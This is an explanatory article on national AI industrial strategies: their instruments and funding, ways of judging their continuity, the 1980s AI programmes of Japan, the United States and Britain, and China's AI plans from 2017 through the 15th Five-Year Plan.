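# Government AI industrial strategies: how national plans are designed, funded and kept going

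## What a national AI plan consists of

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI) across a country. It may or may not come with funding. Some are called "action plans" or "strategic programmes". Most serve industrial policy, meaning government action to shift an economy towards chosen industries or technologies, though many also cover ethics, schools and public services. Canada published the first in March 2017, and China and Finland followed later that year.

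By the end of 2025, 95 countries had a national AI strategy, up from 49 at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022, according to Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). Their search covered 205 states and found another 30 strategies in preparation. They did not count digital strategies with a chapter on AI or plans for AI in the armed forces. Poorer countries account for much of the recent growth. By 2023 two thirds of developed economies had a strategy, compared with 30% of developing economies outside the least developed group, according to eTrade for all, a UN-backed information service on digital trade. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. The chapter gives no total,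 and its compilers warn that the data record what governments have published and should be read as intent.

National AI plans state similar goals. Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 of them and found support for research in 71, a commitment to ethical use in 68 and an ambition to become a leader in AI in 59. Because the goals are so similar, a reader has to look at the funding to tell a serious plan from a hopeful one.

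### Funded plans and statements of aims

*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, was the first systematic attempt to classify national AI plans. Of the 18 strategies governments had released by November 2018, Dutton classed nine as funded because they were announced with specific policies and a budget. The other nine, including China's, were guiding documents, which stated objectives and left the policies for later. The funded group included Canada's plan and France's, for which President Macron announced €1.5 billion in March 2018. Funding in the group ranged from under $25 million in Australia to nearly $2 billion in South Korea.

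The distinction between funded strategies and guiding documents is useful, but it predicts less than one might expect. Five of the nine governments with guiding documents, including China's, had already begun to carry them out when Dutton wrote. China's plan had suggested AI industrial parks, and the government then announced a $2 billion park for up to 400 companies. "Funded" meant only that a government had named a sum. Dutton deliberately looked at each strategy as first announced, so the survey cannot show whether the money arrived. (CIFAR also runs the Canadian strategy, which the survey presents as the first fully funded one.) Eight years later, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index at the consultancy Oxford Insights, report that many countries still lack dedicated funding.

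A country can also spend heavily on AI without a strategy. Dutton put the United States and Russia in a separate group because both paid for a great deal of AI research, much of it military, without a coordinating document. Money that matters for AI is also often budgeted under other headings. *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of critical essays from the AI Now Institute, therefore includes semiconductor subsidies and competition policy, and cautions that a search for programmes with "AI" in the title will miss much of the relevant policy.

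### The instruments

There is no agreed list of instruments for a national AI plan. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scoring scheme, gives a quarter of its marks for industrial policy to workforce training, a fifth to research incentives and a fifth to domestic production of chips and other hardware. The rest go to computing capacity, energy and international competitiveness. Seven instruments recur in the national cases, and they differ in their cost to the budget and in how quickly a government can withdraw them.

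Research grants appear in nearly every plan. A ministry or research council pays universities, and sometimes companies, for work that they propose. Stanford HAI counted about $15.9 billion in AI-related grants from American federal agencies between 2013 and 2024, in 22,364 awards with a median of $304,000. The legislature normally votes on this spending every year, which makes the cost easy to see and easy to cut. An agency short of money makes fewer new awards, but existing awards usually run to the end of their term, so laboratories may not feel the cut until a year or two later.

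Tax relief reduces what companies owe if they do what the government wants, such as research or building a factory. The CHIPS Act, a 2022 American law meant to bring chip manufacturing back to the country, combines a tax credit with grants. The cost of tax relief is lost revenue, and the finance ministry often cannot know the amount in advance because it depends on how many companies claim. A tax credit is more durable than a grant because it lasts until it expires or the legislature rewrites the tax code. However, it does little for a young company with no profits to tax, unless the government pays out the unused credit in cash.

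A government can also buy shares. Saudi Arabia used its sovereign wealth fund to launch HUMAIN, a company meant to cover everything from data centres to AI models, and China has put state money into chipmakers through a national investment fund. Buying shares requires a large sum at the start, but the state receives an asset in return and may make a profit. A government can easily stop buying new shares, but selling an existing stake quickly can be hard because a young company may have no other buyer at a decent price.

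Compute is the computing capacity, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. Some governments build their own supercomputers. Stanford HAI counted 44 public or part-public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, and 85 in China. Most of the cost of a supercomputer comes before anyone uses it, followed by spending on electricity and staff. A government can cancel a planned machine at very little cost until it signs the contract, which makes the project an attractive target for an incoming finance minister. Once the machine is running, there is little left to save, and its chips age within a few years.

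Other governments pay part of companies' computing costs. Beijing's city government sets aside 100 million yuan a year for this and Shenzhen's 500 million, covering up to half of a company's costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). A city can end such a subsidy at its next budget. The intended companies may not get the full benefit. In the mathematical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), the developer of an AI model can capture part of a subsidy meant for its customers by changing its licence fee. In the model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, compute subsidies always benefit consumers but are worth their cost only where computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Both results are theoretical.

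Governments can support AI companies by buying from them. Stanford HAI found that the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of the $810 million that American agencies committed to AI through contracts and similar agreements in 2024. Purchases come out of departments' ordinary budgets, so they may need no new line in a national plan, and a department can end its support by not ordering again. Purchases are also hard to measure. European governments, for example, often use framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for possible orders over several years. Public records list that maximum, even if the government places only a few orders.

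Training AI specialists takes years. South Korea's 2018 plan provided for six new graduate programmes and 5,000 AI specialists. The training budget pays for teachers, stipends and professorships over many years, in amounts that are modest compared with the cost of a supercomputer. A government can close a programme to new students immediately but normally lets enrolled students finish, so employers notice the shortfall only when the smaller classes graduate.

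Changes to intellectual property law cost the government almost nothing. A text and data mining exception, for instance, lets people copy works for computer analysis without the copyright owner's permission. Japan adopted a broad one in 2018. Any cost falls on authors and publishers. Such changes are probably the hardest of the seven to reverse, because repeal generally takes a new law, and by then companies will have trained models in reliance on the old one.

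### Reasons for intervening, and the objection

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) sets out the standard economic arguments. The first is that a company that pays for research keeps only part of the benefit, because rivals read the results and hire away its staff. Companies therefore do less research than would be best for the country, and a subsidy can make up the difference.

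Coordination is a separate problem. Suppose a data centre is profitable only with a new power station nearby, and the power station is profitable only with the data centre as a customer. Each investor waits for the other, so neither builds. Juhász and colleagues point out that the remedy need not cost anything. The government can get both investors to commit at the same time, or offer a guarantee that pays out only if the projects fail.

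Another argument for government intervention is dependence on foreign suppliers. A company that buys the cheapest imported chip has no reason to consider the risk to everyone else if another government blocks exports. This argument underlies much of the case for sovereign AI, the aim of having models, chips, data or data centres under domestic control. It is also the easiest argument to apply too broadly, since almost any input can be called strategic.

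Critics mostly accept the theory but doubt that officials can apply it well. They argue that governments don't know enough to find where markets fail, and that the well connected will ask for money once governments start handing it out. Governments with the fewest staff are likely to know the least, yet low-income countries target an average of 13 industries in their development plans, more than twice as many as rich countries, according to the World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development*. The AI Now Institute argues that the benefits of AI industrial policy go to a few large firms, most of them American. Its example is the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers access to computing. The government invited AI companies to donate resources, so a public alternative to the big companies ran partly on their equipment.

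Juhász and colleagues reply that a government can back some losers as long as it is able to drop them. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans both to Solyndra, a solar company that failed, and to Tesla, and a portfolio without any failures would suggest excessive caution. This complicates any study of continuity, meaning whether a plan's document, responsible body, money and projects last through changes of government and economic shocks. A project may last for ten years because it is good or because its beneficiaries are politically connected, and a cancellation may be a sign that the policy is working as it should.

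### Why central and local governments pull apart

A new port or training programme suits some producers and places better than others, as Juhász and colleagues note, so a government that builds anything has to choose whom to favour. In most countries, the national government shares that choice with provinces, states or cities. It sets priorities, while local governments typically control land and building permits and, in some countries, much of the money, as the subsidies in Beijing and Shenzhen show. Local governments can keep these powers even when the national government tries to assert itself. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to the states' cooperation, but the order left the states' authority over data centres in place, according to Stanford HAI.

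National and local governments have different interests. A national ministry would like a few strong research centres and no duplication. A mayor would like jobs and tax revenue at home, and gains little from a laboratory in another city, even if it benefits the country. As a result, several cities may each build an AI park that is only half used. Conflict can also arise when the national government wants a data centre built quickly and nearby residents object to the noise and the demand on the electricity grid.

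Matching funds are the usual compromise. The central government pays only if a local government, university or company adds its own money. This discourages frivolous bids, but it also favours places that are already rich and means a budget crisis in one city can stall a national project.

### Four questions about continuity

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that its members were better at setting direction for digital government than at implementing and monitoring it, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*. Four questions make the same comparison possible for AI plans.

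- Is the document still in force, or has a later government withdrawn or replaced it?
- Does the responsible body still exist? It may be a unit inside a ministry, which a new minister can dissolve, or an arm's-length body, which the government funds but whose own board runs it.
- Did the promised money arrive?
- Was the work begun also finished? A supercomputer should be running and a training programme should have graduates.

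Answering the third question requires three separate figures. Announced money is what a government says it will provide, budgeted money is what the legislature or finance ministry grants, and spent money is what has actually been paid out. Published totals often mix the three.

In a hypothetical country, the prime minister announces 100 million for a national computing centre over five years. The finance ministry budgets 60 million, and the other 40 million is supposed to come from provinces and companies, which have not agreed to provide it. The tender runs late, and after five years the agency in charge has spent 25 million on a building and a first batch of chips. A newspaper could accurately report any of the three totals, 100, 60 or 25 million, as "investment in AI". The plan passes on the first two questions, because the strategy is still in force and the agency still exists, but only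 a quarter of the announced money has been spent and the centre is not open.

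## Three AI plans of the 1980s: Japan, the United States and Britain

Governments were making long-term plans for AI decades before Canada published its strategy in 2017. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, and by the end of 1983 the United States and Britain had started their own programmes, partly out of fear of Japan's. All three had ended by 1995, so their continuity can be judged from start to finish, which is not yet possible for any current plan.

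### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had long helped the country's computer makers catch up with foreign rivals. By 1979 officials thought the gap had closed, and they wanted a project that would break new scientific ground. A committee of researchers from universities, companies and government held well over a hundred meetings before it settled on a design at the end of 1981, according to a 1993 history in *Japan Computer Quarterly*, the journal of JIPDEC, a non-profit computing organisation that worked with the ministry. The project was to produce a fifth generation of computer that worked differently from the earlier four, which engineers distinguished by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips.

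The committee bet on combining logic programming with parallel machines. In a logic language such as Prolog, the programmer supplies facts and rules (Anna is Ben's mother, a mother's mother is a grandmother) and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in an ordinary language the programmer writes out the steps to follow. Parallel machines use many processors to work on a problem at once. The two seemed to suit each other because a computer searching through thousands of rules could in principle try many of them at the same time. The target was a prototype with a thousand processors, making between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second.

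In 1982 MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. The plan had three stages: three years for basic components, four for subsystems and three for the prototype. MITI funded all the research, with annual budgets that rose from ¥400 million in 1982 to ¥5.1 billion in 1984 and a peak of ¥7.2 billion in 1991. The total came to about ¥54 billion, or $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. MITI had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance one year at a time, but before the final year it fell only once, in 1985.

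Companies supplied most of the people. They sent engineers to ICOT for about three years at a time and got trained staff back at little cost. Shunichi Uchida of ICOT records in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (1994) that ICOT had 90 members in 1991 and that another 500 people worked on the project at subcontractors.

ICOT built much of what it had promised. It began with PSI, a workstation for logic programming, and made about 100 of them for researchers. Prolog could not express several processes running at once, so ICOT designed a new language, KL1, and then five models of parallel machine to run it. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, lists 512 processors for one model and 256 for another. Uchida gives a figure of about 1,000, which may be a total across machines. A theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, sped up almost in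 proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in algebra. The machines were still some way short of the top of the speed target. In *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, written at the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, Kahaner (1993) reported a forecast that a large machine might reach a billion inferences a second around the year 2000.

ICOT's main software ran only on its own machines, which hardly anyone else had. General-purpose parallel computers came onto the market at about the time the project ended, and ICOT spent two more years adapting its software to them and to ordinary workstations. A standard machine from the American company DEC ran KL1 programs at 3.7 million inferences a second, about eleven times the speed of ICOT's second workstation. The comparison favours the DEC machine, which was several years newer and ran a different logic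 language. Still, ICOT could not pay for a faster design every few years, as a chip maker with customers all over the world could. A committee that MITI set up to assess the project concluded that the results had academic value but were too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The American programme came from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI software were ready for rapid progress and could together produce intelligent machines. He wanted to fund broad research and see where it led, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the fullest history of the programme, describes how Cooper attached an application for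 each armed service: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-planning software for the Navy. President Reagan's military build-up provided the money, and alarm in Congress about Japan helped win support for the programme.

Work on the applications started at the same time as the research they were supposed to use. The Autonomous Land Vehicle suffered most from this. Martin Marietta, the contractor, had to give demonstrations on fixed dates, so its engineers used existing software. In November 1987 the vehicle met its targets, averaging 14 kilometres an hour and steering around plastic rubbish bins in the road. A review panel arrived the next day, and one member complained that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA cancelled the project the following April, after a first phase costing over $13 million. The Army had never shown much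 interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

The Navy's software did better because the Navy helped pay for it and tested it at Pacific Fleet headquarters. By 1987 it could do planning work in ninety minutes that took the staff fifteen hours. The pilot's assistant fell in between. Officials called its final demonstration in 1992 a success, but it had not been used operationally by the end of the decade.

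DARPA planned to spend $95 million on the programme in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. The programme received about $407 million between 1985 and 1988, according to the yearly figures in Roland and Shiman, which was three quarters of the $545 million planned. Some of the gap arose because DARPA handed its research on gallium arsenide chips to the missile defence office. Much of the rest came from a deficit-reduction law of December 1985. Reagan exempted missile defence and military pay from the cuts, so the cuts to other defence programmes were deeper. Congress also reserved $12 million of the 1986 money for a computing centre at Syracuse University, which was not part of DARPA's plan.

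Staff changes did at least as much damage as the cuts. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had recruited to carry out the plan, all left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. The biggest change of direction came when Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, took over the computing office in late 1987. He thought a small agency should wait for the right technology, as a surfer waits for a wave, and that AI was not it. Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989, while Schwartz protected work on parallel computers.

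### Britain's Alvey Programme

A British delegation attended the October 1981 conference in Tokyo at which MITI presented its project. According to John Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, quarrels between government departments and hostility between university and company researchers delayed Britain's response. A committee under John Alvey, the head of research at British Telecom, ended the delay with a report in 1982.

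In April 1983 the British government accepted the Alvey committee's proposal for companies, universities and government laboratories to do research together. Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates, lists four areas: software engineering, dense chips, the interface between people and machines, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", the term then in use for much of AI. Alvey was therefore a broader information technology programme than Japan's and did not aim to build a single machine.

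The Alvey programme was to cost £350 million over five years, with about £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. A speaker in Hansard (1984) called this division of costs, a form of matching funds, perhaps the most important part of the Alvey report. It also made the programme easier for Margaret Thatcher's government to defend, since the government wanted the state to withdraw from industry. The contradiction between that aim and funding the programme is a central question in Keliher (1987), *Policy-making in information technology*, a doctoral thesis on how the government came to approve the programme.

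Debate about a successor to the Alvey programme began before the programme was half over. In November 1985 the Labour MP Chris Smith asked whether a successor would mean less government money, more from companies and more European collaboration, as a minister had suggested that summer. John Butcher, a junior minister, replied that nobody should read the remarks so precisely (Hansard, 1985). Smith's reading turned out to be right. The successor was far smaller. By one estimate, funding for domestic collaboration fell by about nine tenths, and researchers who wanted to keep collaborating turned increasingly to ESPRIT, the European Community's much larger programme.

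### Why each programme ended

The continuity questions from the previous section bring out how differently the three programmes finished.

| | Japan | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the document stay in force? | Yes, for ten years and a one-year extension | It fell out of use around 1990 | Yes, for its five-year term |
| Did the responsible body survive? | ICOT closed in 1995; a successor institute followed | DARPA did; its computing office split in two in 1991 | No, the Alvey directorate was temporary |
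| Did the money arrive? | About ¥54 billion, budgeted year by year | About three quarters of the plan in 1985–88; $1.0 billion spent in all | £350 million is the announced figure, not a record of spending |
| Did the work finish? | Yes, but industry did not adopt the machines | The Navy adopted its software; the vehicle and the pilot's assistant never entered service | Yes, though the last projects ran on to about 1990 |

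Japan's project ended mainly because its term ran out. Its hardware had also failed commercially, which removed the case for another ten years of similar work. The government wound the project down gradually. The budget halved to ¥3.6 billion in the extra year, then fell to ¥1.3 billion for each of the two years of follow-on work. By April 1993 ICOT was down to 40 members and its subcontractors to 50 people. AITEC, the institute that succeeded ICOT, was still publishing news about the technology in 1997 (AITEC 1997).

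Alvey also ran its full term, and because it had no central machine to build, it could hardly fail in the way that Japan's hardware did. The government chose not to repeat it on the same scale, and ministers made that choice without the full evaluation. The National Audit Office published its value-for-money review, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988), three months before the programme's scheduled end. The evaluation that the government had commissioned, Guy (1991), *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology*, came out three years after the scheduled end.

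Strategic Computing had no fixed end, which makes its results harder to explain. Some insiders blamed budget cuts for the disappointing results, and the cuts did delay the parallel computers that several applications needed. But Roland and Shiman put more weight on the technical risk. DARPA had planned to connect parts that nobody had yet invented, and two of the most important, general-purpose expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and computer vision, never worked well enough to connect. Their explanation is more convincing, because the Navy's software, which depended less on the unfinished research, succeeded under the same cuts. Political support then shifted to high-performance computing, meaning fast machines for scientific calculation. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988 and never released a plan for a second phase.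 In 1991 Congress passed a law on high-performance computing, and the programme's most successful research moved under that heading. Strategic Computing formally closed on 30 June 1993, almost unnoticed according to Roland and Shiman.

### The argument over what they left behind

Wolfgang Bibel (1992), a German computer scientist, conceded in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that an economist would have to call the Japanese project a failure, because its economic impact was probably close to zero. He preferred to judge it as basic research, and praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as one framework for both machines and software. JIPDEC's history supports judging it this way, since it lists scientific contribution as an aim from the start, but it dates from 1993, when the results were already known. The way MITI managed the project suggests a more industrial aim. *Evaluation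 of the FGCS Project*, another assessment by a foreign scientist, criticises the fixed phases and milestones as better suited to industrial development than to ten years of basic research.

In *Computer technology* (2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic argues that calling the American programme a "failure" would be misleading, because it mixed research with product development and no single measure fits both. He still found few civilian spin-offs. Thinking Machines, which DARPA supported, built the programme's best-known parallel computers, 90% of which went to federal agencies or defence contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

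Defenders of all three programmes point to the people the programmes trained. Uchida reports that about 30 researchers from the Japanese project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, many with doctorates based on their project work. DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped to produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees. In Britain, Brian Oakley, in *Look Back in Alvey*, credits the programme with a pool of skilled technologists and better relations between companies and universities. Although Oakley directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, he concedes that its impact was apparently less than it could have been, and argues that paying for research is not enough to build a high-technology industry.

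The programmes almost certainly trained people, but the figures come from the organisations that ran them and don't show how many of those people would have trained anyway with other funding. Alic makes a related complaint that Roland and Shiman's history omits how much DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work before the extra billion. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the result to credit to the programme. There is also little evidence of what became of the training. *Report on FGCS Project*, another foreign assessment of ICOT, notes that Japanese manufacturers had taken up little of the technology. Its prediction that they would later draw heavily on ICOT's engineers was a reasonable guess in 1992, but only a guess.

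Self-driving vehicles offer firmer evidence because the work can be followed after the cancellation. *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to a 2002 report from the US National Academies, describes the Autonomous Land Vehicle as the next major advance in outdoor robots. Carnegie Mellon University had begun its own test vehicle, Navlab, under Strategic Computing and continued the work after DARPA cancelled the Army's vehicle. By 1995 the university had built five Navlabs. The second used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which Strategic Computing had largely passed over. A commercial notebook computer controlled the third. DARPA had paid to keep a good research group together, and the group then made progress partly with technology from outside the plan.

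The Japanese project may also have changed how governments organise research. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European companies and universities had very little contact before the 1981 conference, even within one country, and credits the project with changing this. Alvey fits that account, since its founders were responding to Japan and made collaboration a condition of funding. The steep cut in government funding after 1988 was a poor test of whether British collaboration could last, because European money replaced some of it.

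The United States never held a public review of Strategic Computing as a whole. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a later director of its computing office withdrew support before they had finished. He reasoned that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

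## China's national AI plans since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets AI goals for ten years or more, ministries write shorter action plans to meet them, and provinces write their own plans. The government also covers AI in its five-year plans for the whole economy. Unlike Japan's Fifth Generation project, China's AI policy has no single institute, single budget or end date. So far, the government has changed course by adding documents and leaving the central plan of 2017 in place. China Justice Observer's legal database lists that plan, the *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), as valid.

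### The 2017 plan

In 2016 the central government had a three-year AI plan under "Internet+", a campaign to spread the use of the internet through the economy (translated in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). In July 2017 the State Council made AI a national strategy with goals up to 2030. The targets below come from the English text in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The "core" industry is roughly the companies that make AI products, and "related" industries are those that grow by using them.

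| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | In step with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | World-leading, with China the main centre of AI innovation |

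A trillion yuan was about $160 billion at the time. The State Council gave no starting figure for 2017. According to Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), the research firm iiMedia put the industry at 15.2 billion yuan that year, so the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target.

The State Council set no total budget for the plan and told officials to make full use of existing funds and draw in private capital. The research programme followed a "1 + N" formula: one new national project on the theory and common technology of AI, plus a number of existing science programmes that would include more AI work. Because the plan had no budget of its own, Dutton's survey classed it as a guiding document, and nobody can compare announced and actual spending for the plan as a whole.

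The State Council built renewal into the plan by asking for annual assessments, a mid-term evaluation and adjustments as the technology changed. The industry ministry soon wrote an action plan for 2018 to 2020, the first of the three stages. The action plan appears in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*.

### From building an industry to using AI

In August 2025 the State Council sent every province and ministry the AI Plus opinions, translated as *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). In Chinese government, "opinions" are instructions to lower levels. The main targets are adoption rates rather than industry size. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent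 economy" and society. The opinions cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation.

The State Council did not specify what its adoption targets, such as 70% by 2027, are percentages of. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. If 75 of every 100 households owned a phone with a built-in AI assistant, but only 20 of every 100 companies had an agent doing any work, an official could report the 70% target as met or as badly missed. Neither figure would show whether households ever use the assistant. If phones count, the 2027 target is probably easy to meet, because people replace their phones every few years and manufacturers now add AI to new models anyway.

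In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. In EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, one chapter covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the next covers applying AI across the economy and government, and a third covers regulation. A separate box repeats the six AI Plus fields.

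Although the five-year plan mentions AI many times, none of its 20 headline indicators measures it. The closest is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which is expected to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. That target is classed as "anticipatory", meaning an expected result, whereas the targets for grain, energy and carbon are "binding". The 70% and 90% adoption targets are not among the indicators, so the government could miss both and still declare the plan a success.

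Much of the 2017 plan carried over. The 2030 deadline is the same, and all three documents support basic research, training, technical standards and open-source software. In 2017 the State Council had already listed factories, hospitals, cities and farms as places to use AI, so the idea was not new in 2025. But the measure of success changed from the sales of AI companies to how widely their products are used.

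Attitudes to foreign technology changed more. In 2017 the State Council encouraged AI companies to buy foreign firms and invited foreign ones to open laboratories in China. The 2026 plan has a section on making supply chains more self-supporting, and its official Chinese text orders "extraordinary measures" on chips ("unconventional measures" in EUCLERA's translation). In between, the United States introduced export controls on advanced chips. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who also wrote for DigiChina, thinks the controls explain the plan's stress on efficiency, because a country short of good chips has to get more out of those it owns. The government wants to pool computing capacity across the country and move organisations onto shared cloud services. A state-backed think tank puts cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States.

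### The bodies in charge

According to Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, four bodies jointly issued the 2016 plan: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's leading group on cyberspace. The 2017 plan gave science officials the lead. A leading group on science reform was to coordinate the work, an office in the science ministry was to carry it out, and a committee of advisers was to consider longer-term issues.

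That arrangement ended before the plan did. In March 2023 the party abolished the leading group and put a new Central Science and Technology Commission in charge of science policy. The science ministry kept a narrower role. The State Council made the NDRC the coordinator of AI Plus. The choice suits the new aim, because a science ministry can fund laboratories but has little influence over hospitals, power companies and farms.

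China's 2017 plan has not faced one of the hardest tests of continuity, a new government that could cancel it, because Xi Jinping has been in power since before it was published. Budgets, however, have tightened.

### Stable support through the tax system

*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives the clearest account of the funding. China's government science budget was 0.9% of GDP in 2025, a share that has been fairly steady under Xi. It pays for laboratories, research institutes and grants in every field, so AI receives only part of it.

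Two tax rules add to this. Firms that the government certifies as "high and new technology enterprises" pay 15% tax on their profits, while most others pay 25%. Separately, a firm can deduct 200% of its research spending from its taxable profit. If it spends 100 yuan on research, it subtracts 200 yuan when it works out its tax. Assuming that it has enough profit to use the whole deduction, the result depends on its tax rate:

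| Research spending of 100 yuan | Firm taxed at 25% | Certified firm taxed at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved by a normal 100% deduction | 25 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Tax saved by the 200% deduction | 50 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Extra saving | 25 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Cost of the research after tax | 50 yuan | 70 yuan |

The certified firm gains less from the deduction because its tax rate is lower, but it still pays less tax overall. If both firms have a profit of 1,000 yuan before research costs and deduct 200 yuan, the certified firm pays 15% of the remaining 800, or 120 yuan, while the other pays 25%, or 200 yuan.

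The OECD bases its measure of such support on the pre-tax income a firm needs to pay for its research. At the 25% rate, a firm that spends 100 yuan on research needs about 67 yuan of pre-tax income to cover the remaining cost of 50 yuan, compared with 100 yuan under a normal deduction. The subsidy is therefore about 33%, close to the just over 32% that DiPippo and colleagues give for China in 2023. The OECD average was 15% and the American figure 3%. For a certified firm, the same calculation gives only about 18%.

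The deduction began at 150% in 2008, rose to 175% in 2018 and reached 200% for manufacturers in 2021 and for all qualifying firms in 2023. The 15th Five-Year Plan includes a promise to raise it again. Tax support for business research grew from 0.06% of GDP in 2013 to 0.24% in 2022, while direct government funding for such research had fallen to 0.04% by 2024.

Other support has shrunk. Cash subsidies to non-financial companies listed on China's stock exchanges fell from about 240 billion yuan in 2022 to 182 billion in 2025. The total value of their corporate tax breaks also fell, from 367 billion to 308 billion, partly because profits were weaker. So although the science budget's share of GDP and the tax rules have been stable, companies receive less in total. The tax rules do little to steer money towards AI, since a battery maker can claim the same deduction as a developer of language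 models.

### A directed plan or a wish list

Many foreign analysts read the 2017 plan as an order from Beijing that the rest of the country carried out. A report for the US Congress, quoted by Zeng, said most analysts saw a unified, "whole-of-government" effort with an advantage over the American one. Eleven provinces announced their own AI policies in 2017 and 2018, which at first seems to support this reading.

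Matt Sheehan offered a different reading in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). He contrasted AI, where private companies do most of the work, with high-speed rail, which central officials planned and state-owned companies mostly built. The central government spent about $360 billion on high-speed rail in a decade. By his count, the AI plan in English has 530 words on objectives and 6,704 on tasks, which include maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. He called the tasks a "wish list" from which an ambitious mayor picks an item that suits the city, supports it with subsidies or public contracts, and hopes that superiors will notice. The part about impressing superiors is inference, because the party does not publish its criteria for promoting officials.

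Zeng goes further, calling the strategy "a loose slogan rather than a concrete policy plan" and arguing that Beijing keeps it vague so that everyone can find something in it. The main evidence is that 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and all 14 published more after July 2017. Many of the later plans continued earlier ones under a new label, which helped provinces claim central support. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

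The timing is good evidence that Beijing did not start the boom, but weaker evidence that the plan made no difference. Provinces were already getting central signals in 2015 and 2016 from the Internet+ campaign. Some of the early plans also cover related subjects, such as Zeng's example from Guangdong, a plan for "intelligent manufacturing". And a count of documents does not measure how much the plan raised provincial spending after 2017.

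The two critics also disagree about how well the system works. Sheehan thought Beijing had chosen a sensible method for a technology with hundreds of uses and had accepted the waste that came with it. He expected it to work better for the economic goals than for scientific breakthroughs, which more funding cannot guarantee. Zeng stresses rivalry between regions and thinks outsiders greatly exaggerate Beijing's ability to coordinate.

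Both wrote before the export controls. DiPippo and colleagues describe a system that has since become more centralised, with Beijing relying less on cash and more on instructions. For example, state bodies must buy computers and software that meet "secure and controllable" standards, which in practice favours Chinese suppliers, and the buyers bear much of the cost. Beijing has also moved to stop local governments from building unneeded data centres. In AI itself, however, it still leaves the fast-moving work to private firms and steers them with incentives and political oversight.

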